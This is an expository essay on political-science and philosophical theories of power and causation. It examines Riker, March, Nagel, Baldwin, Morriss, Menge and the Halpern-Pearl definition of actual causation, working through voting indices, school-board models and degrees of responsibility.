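| Definition | What gives someone power | Riker's result for the three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley and Shubik | Casting the vote that makes a group win | 1/3 each |
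| March | Narrowing the possible outcomes | All equal |
| Dahl | Changing the probability of another person's act | 0 for every pair |
| Cartwright | Pushing someone to comply more than to resist | 0 for every pair |
| Karlsson | Changing another person's reward | 0 for every pair |

The zeros for Karlsson look wrong. Suppose the three are neighbors voting by secret ballot on whether to repave their road, which requires two votes. The new surface is worth 10 to *b*, who votes for it. Unless *c* also votes for it, *a* decides whether *b* gets 10 or nothing, so *a* has power over *b* by Karlsson's definition. But *a* hasn't changed what *b* does. Riker's label covers both Karlsson's definition, which is about what happens to people, and Dahl's, which is about how they behave.

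Riker concluded more broadly from the table that power over outcomes never disappears. Some outcome has to occur, so if one person can't influence it, somebody else can. This holds when votes alone decide, but not when a committee draws lots, because an outcome still occurs and no member influences it.

Even when votes do decide the outcome, members' scores on the Shapley-Shubik index add up to 1 only because the index divides a fixed total among them. Suppose two members of a three-person committee vote by tossing coins. Under majority rule, the third member's vote changes the result whenever the other two split, which is half the time. If the committee must be unanimous, her vote matters only when both the others vote yes, which is a quarter of the time. Her score is 1/3 under both rules, although her vote is half as likely to change the result under unanimity. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*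 (Read, 2011) revisits the more general question of whether one person's gain in power always means an equal loss for others. The index can't help answer that question, because its fixed total already assumes that gains and losses are equal.

### Recipes and complete conditions

Riker traced these differences to two ideas of cause. He took the first from the philosopher Douglas Gasking, who argued in 1955 that causes are like recipes. "Heat causes iron to glow" means roughly that you can make iron glow by heating it. More generally, A is a *recipe cause* of B if people can make B occur by making A occur.

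The second idea is that a cause is a necessary and sufficient condition, meaning that B occurs if and only if A has occurred. For the manager's request to be the cause in this sense, the employee must stay late whenever she asks and never otherwise. Her request would hardly ever be the whole condition, since he also has to be at work that day. Riker observed that when one person uses power over another, one necessary condition is that the other person exists, and that people easily overlook such background conditions when they think about pairs.

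Riker paired recipes with power over people, and necessary and sufficient conditions with power over outcomes. If nobody has a way of making something happen, there may be no recipe cause, just as there may be no power of one person over another. When causes are defined as necessary and sufficient conditions, anything that happens has a cause, even if nobody has identified it, just as someone always has power over the outcome. Riker placed Karlsson at one end and Shapley and Shubik at the other. He thought March had started with recipes and moved toward outcomes because March wanted complete explanations. In Riker's view, this made March's definition more ambiguous than the others but also more honest.

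Riker preferred the second idea. He objected that recipes seem to exclude causes that nobody can manipulate, and that they take everything except the manipulated variable as given.

But "if and only if" has the same weakness Simon found in laws, because the logic alone doesn't show which event is the cause. Riker's stricter version requires the first event to end where and when the second begins, with the same people involved. This puts the events in order, but as stated it seems to make the manager's last remark to the employee a cause of whatever the two do next.

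### Whether Simon left out demand

Riker cited Simon as an example of a recipe theorist. In Simon's wheat example, bad weather reduces the crop and the small crop raises the price. Riker objected that the example assumes stable demand, and that Simon hadn't asked whether his equations contained all the relevant variables.

The first part of the objection fails, because Simon required a self-contained set, with as many equations as variables. The set therefore has to include the demand equation, *P* + 0.05*Q* = 9 in the version used earlier. What the example leaves out is a variable for *changes* in demand. We can add one, as Druzdzel and Simon did for seat belts, with an equation of its own:

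$$P + 0.05Q = D \qquad\qquad D = 9$$

With a crop of 5 million bushels for each inch of rain, the price is *D* − 0.25*W*. Here are four possible years:

| Rain (inches) | Demand (*D*) | Price (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 11 | 6 |
| 12 | 7 | 4 |

The drought of 12 inches is neither necessary nor sufficient for a price of 6 dollars. High demand can produce that price in a wet year, and low demand can prevent it in a dry one. The necessary and sufficient condition is *D* − 0.25*W* = 6. But at any level of demand, each extra inch of rain lowers the price by 25 cents. So the same equations contain both the recipe and the complete condition, and Simon didn't have to choose between them.

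The second part of Riker's objection is better, because a self-contained set of equations can still omit something important, and counting equations and variables wouldn't reveal the omission. Suppose a drought also makes farming families poorer, so that *D* falls by 0.10 for every inch of rain below 20. Then an extra inch lowers the price by only 15 cents, and the model that treats demand as separate from the weather gets the effect wrong.

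Economists had been dealing with shifting demand for decades. According to *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), Wright's 1928 appendix used weather conditions as instruments to estimate how demand responds to price.

### A committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes

In an addendum, Riker tried out a definition of power based on necessary conditions. A participant has more power the more often his action is necessary for an outcome. He applied it to a committee in which *a* has 50 votes, *b* has 49 and *c* has 1, so that a majority is 51. Neither *b* nor *c* can win without *a*, since together they have only 50 votes. The members can join in six orders:

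| Order | Pivotal member | Coalition when it first wins | Members it can't do without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a, b, c* | *b* | *a, b* | *a, b* |
| *a, c, b* | *c* | *a, c* | *a, c* |
| *b, a, c* | *a* | *a, b* | *a, b* |
| *b, c, a* | *a* | *a, b, c* | *a* |
| *c, a, b* | *a* | *a, c* | *a, c* |
| *c, b, a* | *a* | *a, b, c* | *a* |

Member *a* is pivotal in four orders and *b* and *c* in one each, so the Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Riker reported that *a* is necessary in six cases and *b* and *c* in four each. He divided these counts by their total, 14, to get 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

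His counts match the third column, but he described them as memberships of *minimal* winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. When *a* joins last, the coalition contains all three members and isn't minimal, because it would still win without *b* or without *c*. Riker therefore counted *b* and *c* as necessary in two cases where neither was. The only minimal winning coalitions are *a* with *b* and *a* with *c*, and counting their memberships gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

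We could also keep all six orders and count only the members in the last column. That gives 6, 2 and 2 out of 10, or 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The Banzhaf index, which *Voting power* describes, counts the members who are necessary to each winning coalition. It gives the same figures here.

All these measures give *b* and *c* equal power, although *b* has 49 times as many votes. But *a* has one and a half times as much power as *b* by Riker's count, and four times as much by Shapley and Shubik's. Correcting the mistake doesn't settle which measure is best, because how often a member is necessary depends on which cases one counts.

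Riker then showed that he could turn his index into theirs by giving each member a utility of 1 for being pivotal and 0 otherwise. He conjectured that this would always work. It does if the cases are the orders in which members join, because a pivotal member is always necessary to the coalition he completes. The new formula therefore only counts pivots.

Riker took the conversion as evidence that a little recipe causation had "contaminated" the index. I think the index is made of recipe causes. Saying that *b* is pivotal after *a* has joined means that *b* can make the bill pass by voting yes, given that *a* votes yes and *c* votes no. This takes everyone else's vote as given, which is what Riker disliked about recipes. The index repeats this test for each order of joining and averages the results. It is far from a complete explanation of any outcome, since Shapley and Shubik meant it for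 evaluating power *a priori*, before anyone knows what the members want.

### Whether to banish the word

Riker wrote that his first impulse was to banish the concept of power altogether, as Russell (1912) had wanted to do with the word "cause" in *On the Notion of Cause*. He expected little sympathy from his colleagues, so he proposed only that anyone who defines power should state which notion of cause the definition assumes. He also wanted to revise the usual definition toward power over outcomes, though he admitted that Shapley and Shubik's version was too closely tied to committees to serve as a general definition.

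The smaller proposal is a good one. If two researchers disagree about whether *a* has power in the committee, it helps to know that they can both be right, because one means *a*'s effect on the bill and the other means *a*'s effect on how *b* votes.

The case for the larger revision depends on the claim that recipes are unscientific, which is much harder to defend now than it was in 1964. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gasking among the philosophers who built theories of causation on manipulation, along with James Woodward, whose account appeared in 2003. On these theories, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. "In the right way" excludes changes that also affect E by another route. If the manager asks the employee to stay and doubles his pay on the same evening, his staying doesn't show that the request worked.

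(Gasking may not belong on this list. *On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation* argues that later writers misread him, and that this leads them to confuse questions about what causation is with questions about how we learn of it.)

Woodward's approach answers much of Riker's criticism. Since an intervention need not involve human action, the weather can cause a poor harvest even if nobody controls it. Taking other variables as given is also less of a defect than Riker thought, as long as the model includes them and shows what happens when they change. The wheat equations give the effect of rain at every level of demand. Because an intervention is itself a kind of cause, the account may be circular as a definition of causation. That matters to a philosopher who wants to define causation from scratch, but a political scientist who wants to define power in terms of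 causation can take some causes as already known.

Riker allowed that recipes suited questions such as "how can the President control Congress?", as long as researchers said their answers were unlikely to lead to total explanations. But a President who asks this wants to know what would happen if he threatened a veto or gave way on a tax. A total explanation of why last year's bill passed would help him only if it also covered the effects of such moves.

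## March's 1966 verdict on power and the replies to it

Two years after Riker's paper, March asked whether measuring power would help researchers predict decisions. His chapter *The Power of Power* (1966) deals with *social choice*, meaning any decision that depends on the wishes of several people, from a treaty to a family's choice of holiday. Researchers usually treated power as an *intervening variable*, a factor they couldn't observe directly that connected people's wishes with the outcome. March found three versions of this approach. Experimenters varied something like a person's prestige and watched who gave way. Researchers studying towns asked residents who had influence, and those studying institutions looked at offices and voting rules.

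March then examined six classes of models. Power is absent from chance models and unimportant in process models. The other four (basic force, force activation, force conditioning and force depletion) treat power as real but differ over when people use it and how its use affects it.

### Winning by chance

In a chance model, luck decides who wins. If a town has 1,024 active residents and ten disputes, and every resident has an even chance of being on the winning side of each dispute, then on average one resident will win all ten and ten will win nine. Over the next ten disputes, these eleven people would win about half the time, like everybody else, though a researcher who studied only the first ten might mistake them for the town's elite. A list of past winners is therefore poor evidence of power unless the same people keep winning.

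People can keep succeeding without having power. A resident who always agrees with the majority will always win, and she would win just as often if she stayed at home. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls it luck when people get what they want without trying. *Power and Luck* (2012) objects that this kind of narrow definition is no more neutral than its rivals, and that it closes off questions people care about by taking them out of politics. If tax rules favor homeowners year after year without any effort from them, we may still want to know who wrote the rules and why nobody changes them. But those questions are about other people's actions, so a researcher can ask them and still call the homeowners lucky.

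### A school board with fixed weights

In a basic force model, each person pushes the decision toward what he or she wants, and power is the strength of the push. Dahl mentions a definition of this kind by the psychologist John French, for whom A's power over B is the maximum force A can bring to bear minus the maximum resistance B can mobilize. For a group, the simplest version makes the outcome a weighted average of what the members want:

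$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

Here *y* is the outcome, each *x* is what one member wants, and the weights *w* are their powers, which add up to 1. Suppose a school board's chair, its superintendent and the teachers' union each want a certain amount of extra spending, in thousands of dollars:

| Decision | Chair wants | Superintendent wants | Union wants | Board spends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
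| Textbooks | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Buses | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Salaries | 20 | 40 | 90 | 80 |

The textbook decision implies a weight of 0.5 for the chair, and the bus decision implies 0.3 for the superintendent, which leaves 0.2 for the union. With these weights, the board would spend 10 + 12 + 18 = 40 on salaries, but it spends 80, so no constant weights fit all three decisions.

This is a fair test of the model, even though we measured power from outcomes. We worked out the weights from the decisions on textbooks and buses, which gave a prediction about salaries that could fail, and it does fail here. Working out the weights from the salary decision and then using them to explain it would have been circular.

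A researcher could also measure power before any decision. The Shapley-Shubik index, which Riker included among his five definitions, is calculated from the voting rule alone. But if the board uses the same rule for textbooks and salaries, the index is the same for both, so it can't explain why the union does so much better on salaries.

A basic force model might still work for a small group that makes similar decisions over a short period. If the weights from January's salary talks predicted the outcome of February's talks, power would be a useful summary of how the group behaves.

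### When people don't use all their power

French's definition refers to the maximum force, and people rarely use the maximum. A force activation model allows for this by multiplying each person's power by the share of it that he or she uses, *a*:

$$y = \frac{a_1w_1x_1 + a_2w_2x_2 + a_3w_3x_3}{a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + a_3w_3}$$

If the union used all its power over salaries while the chair and the superintendent each used about 5 percent of theirs, the board would spend 80, so the old weights now fit. But other values of *a* would make them fit any figure from 20 to 90, so the good fit is no evidence for the model.

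To test it, we need a separate measure of how much power people use. Say the board's records show the hours each party put into each decision:

| Decision | Chair | Superintendent | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbooks | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Buses | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Salaries | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If each party's weight is just its share of the hours, the model gives 50 for textbooks, 30 for buses and (20 + 40 + 900) ÷ 12 = 80 for salaries. Hours predict all three decisions, and an hour of the chair's time counts for no more than an hour of the union's, so the model no longer includes power.

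If the three parties had spent equal time on textbooks and buses, the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have to come from something other than hours. Combining those weights with the hours for salaries would predict (10 + 12 + 180) ÷ 2.8, or about 72, while hours alone would still predict 80 and power alone 40. If the board then spent 72, we would have good reason to keep power in the model.

According to *Interpersonal Power*, the evidence generally supports the prediction that people are more likely to use their power when more is at stake, using it has fewer drawbacks, the other person is likely to comply and there are fewer other ways to get compliance. This makes activation models more testable, but a good activation model must then include the stakes, drawbacks and alternatives, which may explain much of the outcome by themselves.

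### Power that grows or shrinks with use

Force conditioning models assume that people gain power by winning. Others come to believe that the winner is powerful, so they give way more easily next time. As an example, let two council members, A and B, start as equals, and let A's chance of winning each dispute be

$$\frac{\text{A's past wins} + 1}{\text{past disputes} + 2}$$

A has a 1/2 chance of winning the first dispute and, if she wins it, a 2/3 chance of winning the second. The probability that she wins the first ten disputes is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if coin tosses decided them. After ten wins, her chance of winning the next is 11/12.

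The concept of power is useful in this model because A's reputation predicts what will happen next. It doesn't explain how she became powerful, since she and B started out the same and she won the early disputes by luck. A researcher who saw only the ten wins couldn't distinguish this case from one in which A was the better debater all along. The researcher could learn more by bringing in new colleagues who didn't know the record. They would have no reason to defer to A's reputation, but they might still find her arguments convincing.

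In force depletion models, people use up their power by exercising it. A senator who is owed six favors and uses two on each close vote can win three votes but has none left for a fourth. Anyone who judged his power by his victories would rate it highest just when it had run out. In the conditioning example, by contrast, three straight wins raise the chance of winning the fourth dispute from 1/2 to 4/5. A researcher who can choose between conditioning and depletion after seeing the result can explain a win or a loss equally well, so she has to count favors or measure reputations before the vote.

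Favors and cash are probably depleted by use more than threats are. *Interpersonal Power* lists the loss of resources among the drawbacks of using power, but it also describes research by the sociologist Linda Molm in which coercion became more effective the more people used it. This was true when the people depended on each other and punishment consistently followed a specific act.

### Decisions without power

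Process models explain a decision by how people reach it. March considered models in which people trade, solve a problem together, pass on information, or deal with whatever matter has their attention.

The last kind can be simple. Suppose a town has 10 million dollars to spend and considers projects in the order they arrive, approving each one it can still afford. A library costs 6 million, a pool 5 million and a rink 4 million. If they arrive in that order, the town builds the library and the rink. If the library comes last, the town builds the pool and the rink. The library's supporters can therefore lose even though nobody's wishes or power changed. If a clerk chose the order, we might say that she had power, but if the order depended on which letter arrived first, we couldn't say that of anyone.

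Problem-solving has a similar effect on the concept of power. An engineer tells a committee that the ground at one site won't support a bridge, and it chooses another. Her report changes the decision, so by the but-for test she influences it. But if any competent engineer would have reported the same thing, the condition of the ground explains the decision better than anything about her does.

Exchange is a harder case, because a trade also gets people to do things. In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin describes a man who wants a loaf of bread. He could pull a gun on the shopkeeper or beg, but he pays the marked price, and the shopkeeper does something she wouldn't otherwise have done. By Dahl's definition, buying bread is an exercise of power. Baldwin notes that March accepted that exchange models could explain power but thought we probably wouldn't want to use them that way. Baldwin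 treats this as an assertion that still needs an argument.

March's side has a reasonable argument. If we know the price, what the bread costs to make and how much the customer wants it, we can predict the sale. Adding that the customer has power over the shopkeeper doesn't change the prediction. But exchange can't replace every use of the word "power". In another of Baldwin's examples, A secretly controls the temperature in B's room and gets B to take off a sweater. A causes B's behavior without any trade, and a structural equation for the sweater would describe the case well.

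### How strong the verdict is

We can set out the argument against power as an explanation like this:

1. To explain a decision by power, researchers must measure power separately from that decision.
2. A separate measure helps only if power stays fairly stable from one decision to another, or if researchers can predict how it changes.
3. In complicated systems, constant powers don't fit the decisions people make.
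4. Activation, conditioning and depletion can make power fit, but only measurements of effort, reputation or spent resources make these models testable.
5. Once researchers have those measurements and understand the process, power adds little to their predictions.
6. Therefore power adds little to explanations of choice in complicated systems.

Premise 4 doesn't establish premise 5. A car's speed depends on how hard the driver presses the pedal, but the size of the engine still matters. Likewise, we need both hours and power to explain why the board spends 72 on salaries. Whether power adds anything once we know the hours is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a school board and a parliament.

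March found power a disappointing concept for modeling complicated systems of choice, though he allowed that it is useful in many other situations. He didn't conclude that power is meaningless or that nobody has any. *Interpersonal Power* reports a stronger conclusion, that power is superfluous and that treating force, authority and influence as a single process leads to a dead end. The verdict on complicated systems is easier to defend. It means that anyone who adds power to a model of such a system has to show that the predictions improve.

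### Nagel on preferences and Baldwin on scope

Nagel's 1975 book kept the causal theory but treated an actor's preferences as the cause. He defined a power relation as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome. A president has power over a bill if Congress would have passed a different one had he wanted something different. This can be true even if he never mentioned the bill, since Congress may have guessed what he would veto. Baldwin reports that Nagel thought students of influence generally needn't look for exact sequences of action and response.

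This definition resolves some of the cases that troubled earlier ones. The manager's accidental sigh as she passes an employee's desk does not give her power over his evening, since her wishes play no part. The homeowners have no power over taxes if the rules would be the same whatever they wanted. The minister who pressed his civil servants just hard enough to keep every recommendation at zero has power over the recommendations, because his wish determined them.

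The definition also has the odd result that a newborn who wants to be fed at three in the morning has considerable power over when its parents sleep. Some people will accept that, but it shows how far the definition is from command or status. Preferences are also harder to observe than requests, and people sometimes adjust them to what they expect to get. If civil servants learn to want whatever the minister will approve, their wishes will match the outcome without causing it.

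Nagel could describe the school board without assuming that the union has one amount of power. With hours fixed as in the table, an extra thousand dollars in the union's salary demand raises spending by about 830 dollars, while the same increase in its textbook demand raises spending by 200. Both are causal effects of what the union wants, but they differ because of the hours, which aren't part of the definition.

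According to *Interpersonal Power*, Nagel's narrower concept led to little further progress, possibly because causal modeling gives little insight into the process that connects causes with effects. That seems too harsh on causal modeling, since a model can easily include the hours that come between a party's wishes and the outcome. The criticism applies better to research that stops at measuring the size of the effect. A researcher who knows that the union has more influence over salaries than over textbooks still has to find out why.

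Baldwin (1979) discusses a similar failure of prediction, in which strong states fail to get their way. He objects that analysts can blame a lack of skill or will after any failure, however badly they estimated the state's resources. If B is a masochist, A's threat to beat him was never going to work, so it is a mistake to blame A's lack of skill. Estimates of power should include from the start how likely the state is to act with skill and commitment.

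One of his targets is a formula by Ray Cline, a former CIA official, for a nation's perceived power:

$$\text{Power} = (\text{Critical mass} + \text{Economy} + \text{Military}) \times (\text{Strategy} + \text{Will})$$

In Cline's formula, critical mass means population and territory. The formula is close to a force activation model, because strategy and will determine how much the resources count. Cline scored forty nations, giving the United States 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5, partly because he gave Soviet strategy 0.8 and American strategy only 0.3. Baldwin complains that the formula mostly ignores scope and domain, so it can't show whether the extra Soviet units would help win a war, a trade agreement or a vote at the United Nations.

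Baldwin's remedy is to specify scope and domain before estimating anyone's power, just as an architect needs to know whether she is building a birdhouse or a cathedral before she can judge whether she has enough material. Harold and Margaret Sprout, whose work Baldwin follows, admitted that covering every nation and contingency would take millions of combinations, but they thought analysts could eliminate the unlikely ones. Baldwin would start by assuming that a resource works only in particular situations, and give up the assumption where evidence shows that it works more widely.

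For the school board, this means separate weights for textbooks, buses and salaries. That many weights could fit any outcome. Each set of three weights adds up to 1 and so has two free numbers, which gives us six free numbers to explain only three decisions. Baldwin's remedy becomes testable when we have several decisions of each kind and decide beforehand which belong together. If the union's weight in three earlier salary decisions predicts the fourth, then specifying the scope has made power useful for prediction.

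It defends power only as a set of local causal effects, a narrower concept that March would have had little reason to object to. This answers the complaint that power never predicts anything, but it means giving up the hope of explaining textbooks, wars and family arguments with one variable.

### Power as an ability

Other writers thought the causal theory was wrong about what kind of thing power is. In 1975 Terence Ball argued that political scientists had borrowed their picture of power from mechanics, in which one body moves another by pushing it. In his view, power is a capacity that someone can have without using it. If so, the union's small effect on textbooks doesn't show that it has little power over them, because it may not have tried to influence them.

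Jeffrey Isaac (1987) located these capacities in lasting social relations. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge 2018) uses Isaac's example of a teacher, who has the power to direct a class because of the relation between teachers and students. The students may sometimes ignore her, but she keeps this power because the relation remains. A record of how often they obeyed would therefore only be evidence about her power.

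Peter Morriss, whose book also appeared in 1987, agreed that power is an ability and was a leading defender of that view. He warned against confusing power with its exercise or with the resources that make it possible. But he didn't think this allowed power to explain events, a position close to March's. As Menge reports, he compared power to opium's power to put people to sleep. If we say that a man fell asleep because opium has this power, we have said that opium makes people sleepy, but not which of its properties has this effect.

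Menge replies that explanations of this kind can still be informative. When we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, we know to look for something about the glass rather than an unusually hard blow. When we mention an ability, we may be referring to whatever makes it possible, which Menge calls its causal base. The causal base of a manager's power over her staff includes the payroll office, the security guards and everyone else who would act on her decision to dismiss someone.

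Menge takes another of Morriss's arguments more seriously, that these bases have too little in common for a general theory of power. Lifting fifty pounds, speaking German and getting people to work late are all abilities, but we wouldn't expect one theory to explain them. Menge argues that power can explain many different social events only if it is a *stable causal capacity*, a tendency that works in a wide range of circumstances. Aspirin has one, since it tends to relieve headaches even if something else sometimes interferes. A boss doesn't have one if her colleagues follow her orders only because they can't bear to see her sad, since she would lose her power if they liked her less.

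Menge considers three possible bases for a stable capacity:

- **Physical force:** a robber with a gun can make someone hand over a wallet or sign over a house. But the signature gives him the house only if other people and institutions treat it as valid.
- **Resources:** money, newspapers and machines are useful only to people who have reliable access to them, and access depends on others respecting it. An account that starts from resources has already assumed some of the power it was supposed to explain.
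- **Acceptance:** people may obey because powerful groups have shaped their beliefs, but then something has to keep the beliefs in place. They may also have good reasons to accept a leader, as members of a worker-owned company might, but those reasons can disappear when they get better offers elsewhere.

The last point also applies to Simon's employee, whose zone of acceptance depends on his alternatives. Menge concludes that a general theory of power is unlikely, but admits that the failure of three candidates doesn't rule out a more complex theory. Theories of power in one kind of society remain possible.

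The standard may be too demanding. Aspirin also depends on background conditions, including a working human body, and we call its capacity stable because most people have one. Employers' power to dismiss staff depends on courts, payrolls and labor markets, but these exist in much of the world. A theory that covered most modern workplaces would be narrower than Menge's target but still very useful. It couldn't explain much about power in a family, however, so Menge seems right to doubt that a single concept could explain both.

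### What an ability adds to its causes

Suppose three shop managers can all get their staff to stay late. One can dismiss them, one is well liked and one pays a large bonus. The next table shows what would probably happen after two changes, if nothing else changed:

| Basis of the manager's power | Staff stay late now | After a law bans dismissal for refusing overtime | After the manager insults the staff |
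| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bonus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If we know how each shop works, we gain nothing by adding that its manager is powerful. We can derive her ability from the equations by setting her request to 1 and seeing what the staff do. The equations also give the other two columns, which we couldn't predict from her ability alone.

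The word "power" is more useful when we know less. A supplier who wants to deliver at nine in the evening needs to know that all three managers can keep their shops open, and may not care how. "Each manager can get the staff to stay" also describes what the three shops have in common better than separate accounts of dismissal, liking and bonuses. Citing an ability can therefore summarize a pattern that the details make hard to see, and someone may reasonably call that an explanation, but the ability isn't an extra cause alongside the threat, the liking or the bonus.

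An unused ability is only an apparent exception, because it affects people through their beliefs about it. Employees often comply because of what a manager could do, without any threat from her, and *Interpersonal Power* cites experimental support for this kind of effect. If head office quietly took away her right to dismiss people, they would go on complying until they found out. Menge points out that we may still need her actual powers to explain why employees reliably believe in them. A causal model can include both, with her right to dismiss people affecting what they believe, and their beliefs affecting whether they stay.

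Morriss thought we needed the concept of power for other purposes, such as deciding whom to hold responsible. If a harbor master could have closed the port before a storm but didn't, we may blame him for the ships that sank. If he had no authority to close it and nobody would have listened to him, he has a good defense. His ability affects whether we blame him even when we know everything about the wind, the waves and the ships.

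## Who caused the outcome, and to what degree: actual causation, 2001 to 2026

Questions of credit and blame also arise if the harbor master does close the port and the ships lose a day's trade. Suppose his weather forecaster and his chief pilot both told him to close it, and either one's advice would have been enough. He plainly acted on advice, but neither adviser passes the but-for test, because if either had kept quiet, he would still have closed the port on the other's advice.

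An *actual cause* is what caused a particular outcome, as opposed to what tends to cause outcomes of that kind. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition, based on structural equations, that can handle the case of the two advisers. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

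### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Let *F*, *P* and *C* be 1 if the forecaster advises closing, the pilot advises closing and the port closes, and 0 otherwise. The equation for the port is

$$C := F \text{ or } P$$

For the forecaster's advice to be an actual cause of the closure, three conditions must hold:

1. Both events occurred: she advised closing, and the port closed.
2. Under some permitted change elsewhere in the model, the closure depends on her advice.
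3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If she sneezed as she spoke, "she advised closing and sneezed" isn't the cause, because the advice meets the other conditions without the sneeze.

The versions differ only in the second condition. The 2001 version allowed changes to what other people did. If the pilot had kept quiet, the port would have closed with the forecaster's advice and stayed open without it, so her advice is a cause, and the same reasoning makes the pilot's advice a cause too.

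This would be too generous without a further restriction. Suppose the forecaster phones, the harbor master closes the port, and the pilot's letter arrives later and stays unopened. Most people would credit the phone call alone. But if she hadn't phoned, he would have opened the letter, and the closure would have depended on that. To tell the two apart, the model needs a variable *R* for whether he reads the letter:

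$$R := P \text{ and not } F \qquad\qquad C := F \text{ or } R$$

The 2001 definition also requires the outcome to survive the permitted change as long as the candidate cause stays in place, even if we put variables on the path between them back to their actual values. So we take away the phone call, leave the letter in the mail and put *R* back to 0. The port stays open, and the letter therefore isn't a cause. (The standard example in the literature is a pair of children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first.)

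Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a counterexample to the 2001 version. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C hadn't. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to occur when only part of the permitted change is made, whichever part that is. If C holds his fire and B still doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

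In 2015 Halpern replaced all this with a simpler rule, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. In the letter case, if we hold *R* at 0 and remove the phone call, the port stays open, so the call is a cause. The letter is not a cause, because the closure doesn't depend on it whichever variables we hold fixed.

The new rule also treats elections better. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, every version excludes B's two voters from the causes of A's victory. But if a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the older versions include them, because if eight of A's voters had gone to the third candidate, a switch by one of B's voters to that candidate would have produced a tie. The 2015 version doesn't allow us to move the eight voters, so it still excludes B's.

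It gives a less familiar answer for the two advisers who spoke at the same time. If we hold the pilot's advice fixed, the closure doesn't depend on the forecaster's. The port stays open only if we remove both, so the cause is the pair, and each adviser's advice is only *part of a cause*. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense. The distinction still separates this case from one in which the harbor master needed both advisers to agree, where each adviser's advice would pass the but-for test.

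Halpern admits he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) set out twelve more definitions and recommended one.

### How many others would have had to act differently

On the 2001 definition, everyone who votes for the winner of an election is a cause of the victory, whether the margin is one vote or eleven. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a number to separate these cases. Let *k* be the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the party in question. Then

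$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

In an 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch sides to make the count 6–5, at which point one more switch would change the winner. So *k* is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 for each of the six in the majority, so each has a responsibility of 1, and the five losers have none. The six degrees add up to 6 rather than 1, so they aren't shares of a whole. Each of the harbor master's advisers has a responsibility of 1/2.

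Now take Riker's committee, with 50 votes for *a*, 49 for *b* and 1 for *c*, and 51 needed to pass a bill. If all three vote yes, *a* has a responsibility of 1, because no bill can pass without *a*. The bill would pass without *b* as long as *c* supported it, so *b* becomes critical only if *c* switches, and *b*'s responsibility is 1/2. The same goes for *c*. Other votes give other figures:

| Who votes yes | Result | *a* | *b* | *c* |
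| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Passes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *a* and *b* | Passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* and *c* | Passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | Fails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The committee's power indices are the same in every row because they depend only on the voting rule. They are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 by Shapley and Shubik's method, and 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 by Banzhaf's. Responsibility varies with how the members voted, so the member with one vote can have as much responsibility as the member with 50, or none.

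The last row looks wrong. The bill could have passed only with *a* and *b* or with *a* and *c*, so *a* was essential either way, but the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest number of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection about a case with the same structure and proposes dividing responsibility by the Shapley value, the general method behind the Shapley-Shubik index. For the failed bill, that would give *a* 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. However, such shares compare people only within one case, whereas Chockler and Halpern wanted to compare a voter in a landslide with a voter in a close race.

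They also defined a *degree of blame*, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she knew beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and no one knows which, the marksman who fires it has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor's degree of blame for giving a patient a fatal drug may depend on whether we use what she knew about its side effects or what she should have known.

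According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016), degrees of responsibility match, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility. But they don't fully explain how people assign responsibility within committees. In the experiments reported in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, groups with weighted votes divided money, and recipients who thought the division unfair could punish individual members. They mainly punished the member who had the power to propose. If *b* proposes an unfair division and only *a* joins *b* in voting for it, both votes have a responsibility of 1. Including the proposal in the model would give *b* two acts with a responsibility of 1, but the definition has no rule for adding them up.

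### Shares of causation

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees wanted a measure that divides an outcome into shares. In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), they start from a test used by legal theorists, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of events that actually occurred. If three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough, no single walker was needed. But each walker's act still counts as a cause, because each belongs to two pairs that could have lifted the trunk, and each pair needed both its members.

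An act either belongs to such a set or it doesn't, so Braham and van Hees measure degrees of causation by counting the sets in which an act is necessary. When the whole committee votes yes, the sufficient sets are *ab*, *ac* and *abc*. Member *a* is necessary in all three, and *b* and *c* in one each, which gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

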